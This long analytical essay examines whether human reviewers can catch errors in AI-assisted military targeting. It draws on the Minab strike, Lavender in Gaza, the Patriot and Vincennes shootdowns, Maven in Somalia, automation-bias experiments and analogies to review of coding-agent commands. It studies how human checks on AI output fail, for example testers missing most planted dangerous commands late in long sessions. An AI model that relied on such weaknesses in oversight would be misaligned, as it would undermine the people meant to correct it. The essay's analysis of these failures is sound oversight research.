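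Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, because a military that doesn't assess its AI-assisted operations can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

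The software engineers who tuned Claude Code's automatic check to past incidents had a log of them, but officers outside the Minab inquiry have no published findings to learn from. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. Three weeks after the vote, the findings were still secret.

IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that in September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate both Minab and the Chinese ship, and to find out whether other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed. The last request matters for anyone generalising from the known cases, because a ruined school or a near-war with China attracts attention, while a wrong target that turned out to be an empty shed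 probably would not.

### Lavender in Gaza

The Minab reviewers apparently did not know that the recommendation was wrong, whereas Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly approved lists of people even though they knew that about one name in ten was a mistake.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender, which scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war.

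The officers said that a reviewer often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was male. The army had checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and found that about 10% were wrong. The system sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, or people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

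Checking the target's sex could catch only one kind of error. The armed groups have few if any women fighters, so a woman on the list was probably there by mistake, but a man listed by mistake, such as a policeman or a militant's cousin, would pass the check. Suppose that ten of every 100 people on the list are there by mistake and that two of those ten are women. An officer who does this check perfectly will catch only those two, no matter how long it takes. To catch the other eight, the officer would need to look at why the system had marked each person, which the army reportedly did not require.

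The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. That requirement could coexist with 20-second approvals, since it doesn't specify how long an examination must take. But the accounts conflict on whether the software identified people as militants, and outsiders have not been able to inspect it.

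If the officers' testimony is accurate, automation bias explains only part of what happened. They said the army gave general permission to use Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after the sample check. The people who gave that permission knew the approximate error rate and accepted it. An individual officer might have known that the machine made mistakes and approved its suggestions because that was the job. One officer, quoted by The Guardian, recalled having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

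Commanders also decided how high a score had to be for someone to be treated as a target. The officers described lowering the cut-off when the army wanted more targets, which adds people the system is less certain about. A 10% error rate measured at one cut-off may therefore be too low for a lower one. Multiplying that rate by 37,000 would not give the number of wrongful deaths either, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and the list kept changing.

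The army also set limits on how many bystanders a strike could kill. Abraham's sources said that in the early weeks it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant. A New York Times investigation into these decisions, published in December 2024, described an order issued on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a single strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces followed the law. On this account, an officer could have spent 20 minutes on a target, identified him correctly, and still approved an attack that he expected to kill 20 other people, so the thresholds that commanders chose probably mattered more than the quality of the review.

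Abraham's sources also said that, to save time, the army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on low-ranking militants. The officers would therefore often have had no equivalent of the error message that eventually alerts developers who wait for something to break.

### A Patriot battery and a British Tornado

Missile-defence crews had trouble with automated advice long before language models, and official inquiries have published far more about those cases than about cases involving language models. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base. Both crew members died, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry.

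Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down. Its computer classified the Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because of the jet's flight path. The Patriot crew thought the missile was heading towards them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The crew had little other information to check the computer's label against. Friendly aircraft are supposed to answer an electronic challenge, but the Tornado did not, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only limited contact with other units that might have known about the jet. The board also criticised the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. It thought the computer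 would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because the jet's path was changing.

This is a standard example of over-reliance, and the evidence for that goes beyond the single decision. The board found that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats and included too little on spotting false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust the software. It is less clear that this crew trusted the system too much. With a minute to act and almost no independent information, a competent crew might have made the same mistake. The people who sent the battery into action without its communications equipment had more opportunity to prevent it.

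### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, according to O'Connor. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack.

The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles, correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. Yet crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew remembered with the system's data tapes and found that the two conflicted. It suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had played a major part. After someone called the aircraft an F-14, crew members appear to have interpreted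 later readings to fit that belief.

Kahn and colleagues treat the case as one of bias against automation, which is fair in that the crew acted against correct information they had available. But Aegis only displayed numbers, which people misread or misreported. It did not advise the captain to hold fire. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a smaller display and compare successive figures to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The inquiry recommended changing the display. Even accurate output can be of little help to a reviewer who has to work out its meaning during a battle.

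The passengers of Flight 655 would probably have survived if the crew of the *Vincennes* had trusted their machine more, whereas less trust might have saved the Tornado's crew, so a general instruction to be sceptical of AI would be a poor lesson to draw from Minab or the Chinese ship. In both shootdowns people had only minutes, believed they were under attack and heard an alarming label early on. The comparison is possible largely because the Pentagon released a version of the *Vincennes* inquiry within two months.

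### Did civilian harm in Somalia rise because of Maven?

Single disasters can't show whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall. Shabibi (2026) tries to answer this for the whole US campaign in Somalia. *Maven's dawn*, which Airwars and The Intercept jointly published in November 2026, reports that civilian harm rose after the US military introduced AI to its targeting there.

Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. By then the United States had been carrying out covert raids and drone strikes in Somalia for more than a decade, mainly against the militant group Al Shabaab. Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known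 American wars such as Iraq and Afghanistan.

That remark makes it harder to blame the software. If commanders in Somalia had looser rules and less oversight than elsewhere, civilians were in greater danger there whatever tools the military used. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump had also relaxed restrictions meant to protect civilians by declaring parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. US strikes became much more frequent over the next two years. More strikes under looser rules would probably kill more civilians with or without AI, so comparing the years before and after December 2017 can't isolate Maven's effect.

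A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not. Outsiders can't make that comparison because, as Shabibi acknowledges, the number of strikes that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified. They would also need to know deaths per strike, not just total deaths. If 30 strikes kill 6 civilians in one year and 60 strikes kill 12 in the next, total deaths double but deaths per strike stay the same.

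Shabibi's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm, is better supported. Advocates who say AI makes war more precise would need the same classified records to prove it. However, a lack of evidence for a benefit does not show that AI caused the additional deaths.

It can be hard to tell whether the machine was wrong, as in a strike in Syria in October 2019 that Shabibi describes. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Even if Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle.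 An analyst asked to confirm the detection would have been right to approve it, but doing so would not have shown who was inside.

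## Do soldiers over-accept machine advice in experiments?

Investigators of a real strike can rarely establish both that the machine was wrong and that someone could have noticed. Experimenters can settle both points in advance by planting wrong advice, then count how many people follow it. Several teams have done this with simulated military decisions, with widely differing results. In one pair of experiments, civilians abandoned most of the decisions a robot disagreed with. Officer cadets in the United States and Australia were much harder to mislead. Israeli military personnel were warier of strikes when the intelligence came from a machine instead of a person.

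### How often people take wrong advice

In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, published *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, which describes an experiment that gave civilians simulated control of an armed drone. Participants saw photographs of possible targets for less than a second each, with a symbol showing whether the target was hostile. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with the decision, and the participant could change it. The researchers had warned everyone that the robot might be wrong, and its responses were random.

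When the robot's advice contradicted their decision, people reversed it about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing. They had reason to take the task seriously, because the researchers had first shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage that drone strikes cause.

Whether it is a mistake to give way depends on how good the adviser is. Take a choice with two options, and let s be the chance that a person's first answer is right and q the chance that the adviser is right. If their mistakes are independent, then after a disagreement the person's own answer is right with probability

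s × (1 − q) / [s × (1 − q) + (1 − s) × q]

When a person and an adviser disagree, the person is more likely to be right whenever their accuracy, s, is higher than the adviser's, q. Someone who is right 70% of the time should keep their answer when a robot that guesses disagrees, because they will be right in 70% of those disagreements. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, they should switch, because they would be right in only about 21% of disagreements.

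Holbrook's participants behaved as if the robot's memory were better than theirs, without good evidence that it was. But they couldn't look at the marked photograph again, so they had only a fading memory of it to compare with the robot's advice. The experiment shows that people defer to bad advice when they are unsure. It can't show whether they would have skipped a check if one had been available.

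Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave people advice they could check. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile, using a guide to three features of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could keep or change their answer.

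The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education who had done the same task in 2022 for an international survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to determine the answer, so anyone who checked the picture competently would have caught the wrong advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 rounds with AI advice (3.9%), and the public group did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

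Those totals include rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this mistake. In rounds with wrong advice, cadets made it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3), after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI. By either measure, cadets made the mistake less than half as often as the public.

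The public group may have been bad at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and a clear picture, they got 52% right, compared with 77% for the cadets and 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is right 52% of the time should defer to almost any competent adviser, so much of the public's switching may have been sensible given what they knew. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

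Counting switches also misses some of the AI errors that cadets failed to catch. A cadet might have mistaken a hostile aircraft for a friendly one before the AI made the same mistake. That cadet had no reason to switch and so didn't count as biased, despite accepting wrong advice. Subtracting 8.3% from 100% therefore doesn't give the rate at which cadets detected the AI's errors.

A bigger problem is that the figures for algorithm aversion apparently count everyone who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and the public did so in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups. But the AI was right in about half of those rounds, or roughly 258 of the cadets' 516, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten pieces of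 good advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, so it is better to set the 44% aside.

The researchers also describe the cadets as better calibrated, partly because cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing. The public group hardly distinguished between the two. But the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, although it makes sense to give more weight to a well-tested system outside the laboratory. Cadets who respond to claims about testing could also be swayed by exaggerated claims.

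### When the target is in plain view

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes a simulation that looks more like combat. The researchers ran it with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each cadet played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting a patrol, and watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger appeared near the patrol. The cadet could move a crosshair over the stranger and click to shoot, but the rules allowed shooting only after a positive identification of hostile intent.

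In some clips the stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and in others the stranger walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers also varied clothing, sex and the sharpness of the picture. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels, like those object-recognition software draws around people and things, and some had none. This design is good for detecting harm from wrong advice, because the same scene without a label shows how often people make mistakes without advice.

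Cadets were about as likely to make the right decision with correct labels, incorrect labels or no labels, and the differences were not statistically significant. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer paper from the same project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, attributes this to "relatively straightforward" situations in which people felt confident in what they saw.

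That fits the clips with the phone and the gun. If we read the published estimates as an ordinary logistic model, cadets watching this sharper footage decided correctly around 95% of the time, so a label had little to add. It fits the clips with the cabin less well. On the same reading, cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. They may have felt confident in what they saw, but they were often wrong. A correct label could have helped them a lot, but it made no detectable difference.

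Dobos and colleagues had told the cadets that the labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. The sample was also small. The 81 cadets made 972 decisions in total, and the researchers divided these by setting, picture quality and type of label, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result still counts against the idea that soldiers obey whatever the software displays, since these cadets, if anything, paid it too little attention.

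### Does knowing more about AI help?

West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and they scored higher than the public group on an index of AI background (0.41 against 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1). This knowledge may explain their better results, but the survey that supplied the public group was designed to test a more complicated idea.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries across North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, and people who know a little to trust it too much, because they think they understand it but haven't learned where it fails. They expected people who know a lot to be able to tell when it needs checking. These predictions are based on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners with a little knowledge are the most overconfident.

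Broadly, people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more showed automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. How much people relied on advice also depended on how hard the task was, how much they trusted AI in general, and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

The "background" score combined factual knowledge with familiarity and experience, such as programming or using translation apps. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so a score at the top end of the curve usually meant that someone had used AI or heard a lot about it, not that they could explain how it works.

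Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one point in time without training anyone, so their curve can't show that a person would follow it during a course. If people did follow it, a short introduction could make a wary beginner overconfident before further training made them careful. That possibility is worth testing in armies that are giving AI tools to tens of thousands of new users after a day's instruction.

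Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because they started further along the curve. Their regression gives this little support. Neither AI background nor general trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and the public remained after adjustment for both. A straight-line term can miss a curved relationship, so the analysis doesn't rule the explanation out. But the cadets also differed from the public in that West Point had selected them, they had military training, and they were better at the task. They also took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had given many people their first experience of fluent but false machine output. The researchers say they can't prove training was the reason.

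### A machine's advice against a person's

At West Point, cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, and the small difference was not statistically significant. The same was true of the public group. Whether the adviser was a computer had little to do with why people changed their answers, so people who follow wrong advice from an AI are not necessarily doing so because it comes from a machine. Some would follow the same advice from a colleague.

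*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, goes further and reports a preference for people over AI. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, by far the largest military sample among these studies. Their project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, had left open whether soldiers would defer more to AI because it seems objective, or less because of its limitations.

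*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

This changed when participants were given information about the basis for the recommendation. According to a reader's summary of the article in a comment on Schneier's blog, participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data for each strike. Shereshevsky writes that more detail eliminated the gap between human and machine. The article's abstract makes a slightly weaker claim, that such explanations reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

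Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account gives the size of the gap or mentions whether any of the recommended strikes were mistakes. The second omission matters more here, because people can be averse to an algorithm and still over-accept its advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all recommended strikes should go ahead, and that officers approve 90% when a person makes the recommendation and 80% when a machine does. The officers prefer the person's advice, but they still approve at least 30 wrong strikes out of every 100 the machine recommends.

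Now suppose an explanation closes the gap by raising approval of the machine's strikes to 90%. Officers then approve at least 40 wrong strikes in every 100, so the explanation has made matters worse. It would have helped if officers had used the extra detail to approve more of the good strikes and fewer of the bad ones. We can't tell which happened from the approval rate alone.

Willingness to approve a strike depends on more than trust in the adviser. The same reader's summary lists a desire for vengeance, conservative politics and being male among the factors associated with higher approval. Someone who wants to hit the enemy may approve a doubtful target whether a person or a machine proposes it. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

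### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured and what they let people check:

| Experiment | Participants | Right answer known to researchers? | What participants could check | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians | Yes | Their memory of a photograph | Reversals after the robot disagreed |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets and 702 members of the public | Yes | A picture and a guide | Switches after advice |
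| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Yes | Video of the person | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Not stated in the abstract | Details of the strike, with more in the second experiment | Willingness to approve |

The West Point experiment comes closest to measuring over-acceptance. The researchers knew which advice was wrong and counted the participants who took it even though they could have discovered the error. The Australian experiment also had known errors and a visible target, but its results show the overall effect of labels on decisions, not how often cadets accepted a wrong label. Holbrook's robot often gave wrong advice, but participants had no way to check it. *Black Box Warfare* measures whether soldiers prefer a human source rather than over-acceptance of machine advice.

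People seem to have resisted wrong advice best when they could see the evidence for themselves. Holbrook's participants had only the memory of a glimpse lasting less than a second, and they mostly deferred to the advice, while the Australians had a moving picture and ignored the software even when it could have helped. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments differed in many other ways, but it fits the results better than the idea that soldiers are simply more sceptical than civilians. If it is right, an analyst looking at imagery is better placed to resist wrong advice than a commander reading a summary.

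A warning that the machine can be wrong doesn't explain the difference. Dobos and colleagues suspect that their warning made the cadets distrust the labels, but Holbrook's participants heard a similar warning and followed the robot anyway.

None of the experiments lasted long enough for participants to build trust in the machine. The West Point adviser was right about half the time over ten rounds, in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. Kahn and colleagues point out that research on automation has found people make more errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen hundreds of sound recommendations is using the consistently accurate kind, but the cadets had neither kind. The cadets also had no time to get tired, and an experiment of a dozen rounds would not have shown the decline that Anthropic measured when testers spent long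 sessions approving a coding agent's commands.

It is harder to say whether imaginary stakes make participants accept more or less machine advice. Nobody dies in a survey, so participants may answer carelessly, and West Point's volunteers earned only a little course credit for finishing. But soldiers who know researchers are watching may want to look responsible. Another reader of Schneier's blog wondered about this, contrasting the Israeli results with reports of 20-second approvals in the Lavender case. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, which would make officers more averse to machine advice in real strikes than in experiments. But a real strike also brings urgency, fear and a commander waiting for an answer, which could have the opposite effect.

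The participants also usually knew when they were dealing with an AI, while the commanders in the case of the Chinese ship apparently did not. Aversion to algorithms can't protect people who don't know an algorithm is involved.

The participants in these experiments also had no orders to trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues accept that standard procedures could direct personnel to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and say the fault would then lie with the organisation, not the operator's bias. They interpret Lavender as reflecting the error levels that commanders accepted, and think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. The wrong recommendation still goes through, whoever is to blame, and a cadet who resists bad advice in a survey might well approve it under such a procedure.

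All of these findings concern errors of commission. The West Point experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants couldn't reconsider their decisions in rounds without advice. The findings therefore don't cover the kind of mistake that some staff reportedly made before the Minab strike, when Maven gave no warning. A suitable experiment would use software that fails to flag a target with an obvious problem, and compare reviewers who had the software with reviewers who didn't. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran a similar experiment with a simulated flight task in 1999.

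Even if aversion to machine advice is real, it might not reduce wrong strikes, because it affects only how officers judge each recommendation. Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a more profound risk than automation bias. In his example, a traditional process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approved the machine's targets only half as often as those from human analysts, they would still approve about 90 times as many.

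## Does what happens with code carry over to targeting?

Experiments with soldiers are few and disagree with one another, so much of the worry about officers approving bad targets rests on how people behave in other jobs. Code review is an attractive source of evidence because researchers can watch it and count mistakes. The argument from code to targeting has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who review AI-written code often approve faults that a competent check would have caught.
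2. Their working conditions are the main reason. The output usually looks right, it takes effort to understand, there is a lot of it, and many faults stay hidden.
3. People who review AI-recommended targets work in similar conditions.
4. Nothing else about military work, such as training or the fear of killing the wrong person, makes up for those conditions.
5. So people who review targets also often approve faults that a competent check would have caught.

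If all four premises are true, the conclusion is likely. None of them is well established yet, though some are better supported than others.

### How firm is the evidence from code?

The evidence that programmers over-accept machine output is fairly firm for permission requests, where testers hired by Anthropic stopped fewer than one in seven of the planted dangerous commands. Nobody has published a comparable detection rate for whole programs, so some writers rely on evidence from other fields. *Human-Machine Teaming in AI-Assisted Software Engineering* cites automation bias in aviation and medicine and says there is "every reason to believe" that it applies equally to AI-written code. That is a reasonable guess, but anyone who relies on it can't then present programmers as new evidence about officers, because the evidence still comes from aviation and medicine.

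Pilots may even be the better comparison. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 experiment with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. The pilots were trained professionals, and outside a simulator the mistake could have killed them.

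It is harder to establish why reviewers let faults through. Thoughtworks has seen people grow complacent as they use coding assistants for longer, and something similar may have happened with Maven. Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first algorithms in Somalia assessed each video frame separately, so their labels flickered on and off. They also picked up everything in view. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the algorithms. A specialist then helped them adjust the display, and some sceptics changed their minds after an algorithm spotted a person in the bushes whom no human had noticed. The analysts' trust apparently changed with what they could see the software do, much as novice programmers' trust in Copilot did.

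But some bad approvals have nothing to do with trust in the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues reserve the term automation bias for cases in which the person had contradicting evidence within reach. They argue that if Israeli officers had no reasonable chance to check Lavender's names, the wrongful deaths resulted from misuse of the system, not automation bias. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, also blame incentives and political resistance to accountability for weak oversight of targeting. An army that allows 20 seconds per name will get bad approvals even from reviewers who distrust the machine. Over-acceptance would then occur in both fields for different reasons, and a remedy that worked on programmers' habits might not help the officers.

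### How alike are the working conditions?

The last column of this table judges whether evidence about code reviewers can stand in for evidence about people who review targets.

| Condition | Reviewing code | Reviewing targets | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Developers can run the program, often within seconds | Nobody can try out a strike; staff can only check the evidence for it | No |
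| How errors show | Crashes show at once; security holes may stay hidden | A wrong target may take months to come to light, or never do so | Only for hidden faults |
| Undoing the harm | Usually possible | Impossible once people are dead | No |
| Who bears the loss | Users, the company and sometimes the reviewer, who has to fix the bug | Mostly people near the target, sometimes friendly forces | Partly |
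| Time per item | Minutes to hours, often with a deadline | Seconds for some targets, much longer for planned ones | Untested |
| Volume | More changes than reviewers can read closely | Hundreds of strikes a day in the Iran war | Yes |
| Reviewer's expertise | From beginners to people who know the project well | Trained staff, with many new users of the software | Untested |
| Access to sources | All the code, but often not the reasons for it | Analysts may have the images; commanders may have only a summary | For analysts more than commanders |
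| Deception | Occasional malicious code | Routine camouflage and decoys | No |
| Layers of review | Tests, then often one colleague | Analysts, lawyers and commanders, who may share the same data | Untested |

The biggest difference is that developers can run a program, so waiting for errors to appear is often a sensible way to write software. An officer cannot justify waiting for a strike to go wrong. Officers might therefore check the output more carefully beforehand than developers do, or they might trust the software more because they have no equivalent of a test to fall back on.

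The software fault most like a wrong target is one that goes unnoticed at first. Codacy's *Automation Bias in AI-Generated Code Review* describes code that handles ordinary cases correctly on a developer's machine but fails once customers are using it. Codacy sells code-checking tools, so it has a reason to emphasize such faults, but they are fairly common. Targeting errors can take much longer to come to light. A US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in February 2024. According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, the US military first acknowledged late that year that the strike had probably killed two civilians, and confirmed one death in July 2025.

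Even then, nobody could say whether reviewers had accepted a bad machine suggestion. A senior US official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, but a military spokesperson later told Airwars and The Independent that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this one did. Khlaaf told PBS that recording when an AI makes a recommendation would be trivial to engineer. Manson has heard the more hopeful claim that systems like Maven could improve accountability because they tag every piece of data, but the tags won't help if the military can't say which strikes involved AI.

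Slow or missing feedback makes reviewers underestimate how often the machine is wrong. If a share e of its output is wrong and reviewers eventually hear about a share v of those errors, the error rate they experience is e × v. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of output is wrong in both fields. A developer who hears about seven in ten errors will put the rate at 7%, while an analyst who hears about one in ten will put it at 1%. The analyst then has much less reason to check. This difference in feedback should make over-acceptance worse in targeting than in code.

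The companies that supply the models also learn less from military use than from coding. Anthropic can count how often Claude Code's users approve a command, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted that he does not know how the military used Claude in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web (2026). Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that Anthropic learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the January raid on Venezuela. One company official worried mainly that Anthropic had never validated the model for compiling target lists.

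More layers of review could make targeting safer than code if the layers are independent. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each examine the evidence independently and catch half of the errors, only one error in eight gets past all three. If the lawyer and the commander both rely on the analyst's description, half of the errors may get through. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon is reportedly using AI even to evaluate whether strikes are legal, so the lawyer could end up using one machine's output to check another's. Developers have a similar problem when an agent writes both the code and its tests. No published figures show how independent the military layers are in practice.

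### Do training and high stakes make up the difference?

Officers may be more careful than developers because they could kill the wrong people. This fits the Israeli soldiers who were warier of strikes recommended by a machine, especially when many bystanders would die, but not the pilots who shut down the wrong engine.

High stakes also push in both directions. As before, p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance of an error and L is the loss if it gets through. Let R be the loss from rejecting a right recommendation. A reviewer who can't check, and who cares only about the expected loss, will approve when

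p × L < (1 − p) × R, which is the same as p < R / (L + R)

For a code reviewer, L and R are usually measured in hours of work. For an officer, both may be measured in lives, since a missile launcher that survives can fire at friendly troops. If L and R both become a thousand times larger, the point at which approval makes sense doesn't change. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet believed a missile was coming at them, so R must have seemed enormous. The laws of war don't let an officer trade the two losses against each other so freely, but officers still fear failing to act.

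High stakes do make checking more valuable. An extra ten minutes is worth spending if it may save lives, so officers have more reason than developers to check when there is time. They have less reason to be cautious where mistakes seem likely to do little harm. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, discuss US planners' expectation that commanders would tolerate less accurate algorithms in a war at sea than in a city, because fewer civilians would be nearby.

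Training is a stronger reason to expect a difference. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, thinks armed forces could manage AI better than companies do because they can test systems, write doctrine and drill their users. For example, US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because the flight computer handles the take-off better than they would. Under their manual, they monitor the launch without intervening. The Navy has worked out when pilots should defer to the flight computer and has trained them to do it.

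A catapult launch, though, is a narrow task that the Navy has repeated many times, unlike choosing targets in a new war. Kahn is also describing what armed forces could do, whereas Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring AI's effects on its users. A former senior official suggested that the rush to deploy the models was the reason. Kahn and colleagues concluded from their case studies that organisations can reduce automation bias, but that mishaps remain possible, especially when users are under stress.

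### Khlaaf's case that the human check is nominal

Khlaaf thinks the human check on AI targeting is close to worthless, and most of her reasons also apply to code. She told PBS that a decision-support system turns satellite images, social media feeds and intercepted communications into a recommendation, which an operator often has only seconds to accept or reject. She says Palantir's software makes it hard to see which output comes from AI or to trace it back, and that the models are too large for anyone to explain their answers. She adds that automation bias persists even when the law requires people to corroborate the algorithm's recommendations.

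The journalist Karen Hao made this argument more bluntly on Science Friday's *How Is AI Being Used In The Iran War?* (2026). She said the reviewer thinks that the computer "has analyzed all this data, so it must be right". The amount of data makes the output impossible to check by hand, but it also gives the reviewer a reason to believe it. Programmers could think the same way about an agent that has read a million lines of code.

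In a statement published by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf concludes that decision support differs only superficially from autonomous weapons in practice. She argues that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable to run autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable to recommend targets to people.

Khlaaf's conclusion holds only if reviewers catch almost none of the wrong recommendations. An autonomous weapon has no reviewer to catch any. If reviewers catch half of them, a model that is too unreliable to use on its own might be acceptable with a reviewer.

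Late in long sessions, Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in twenty. West Point cadets, who could check a picture of the aircraft themselves, seldom changed their answers to match wrong advice. An officer with a few seconds and a summary that combines many sources seems closer to the tired testers than to the cadets, but nobody has published how often such officers catch errors.

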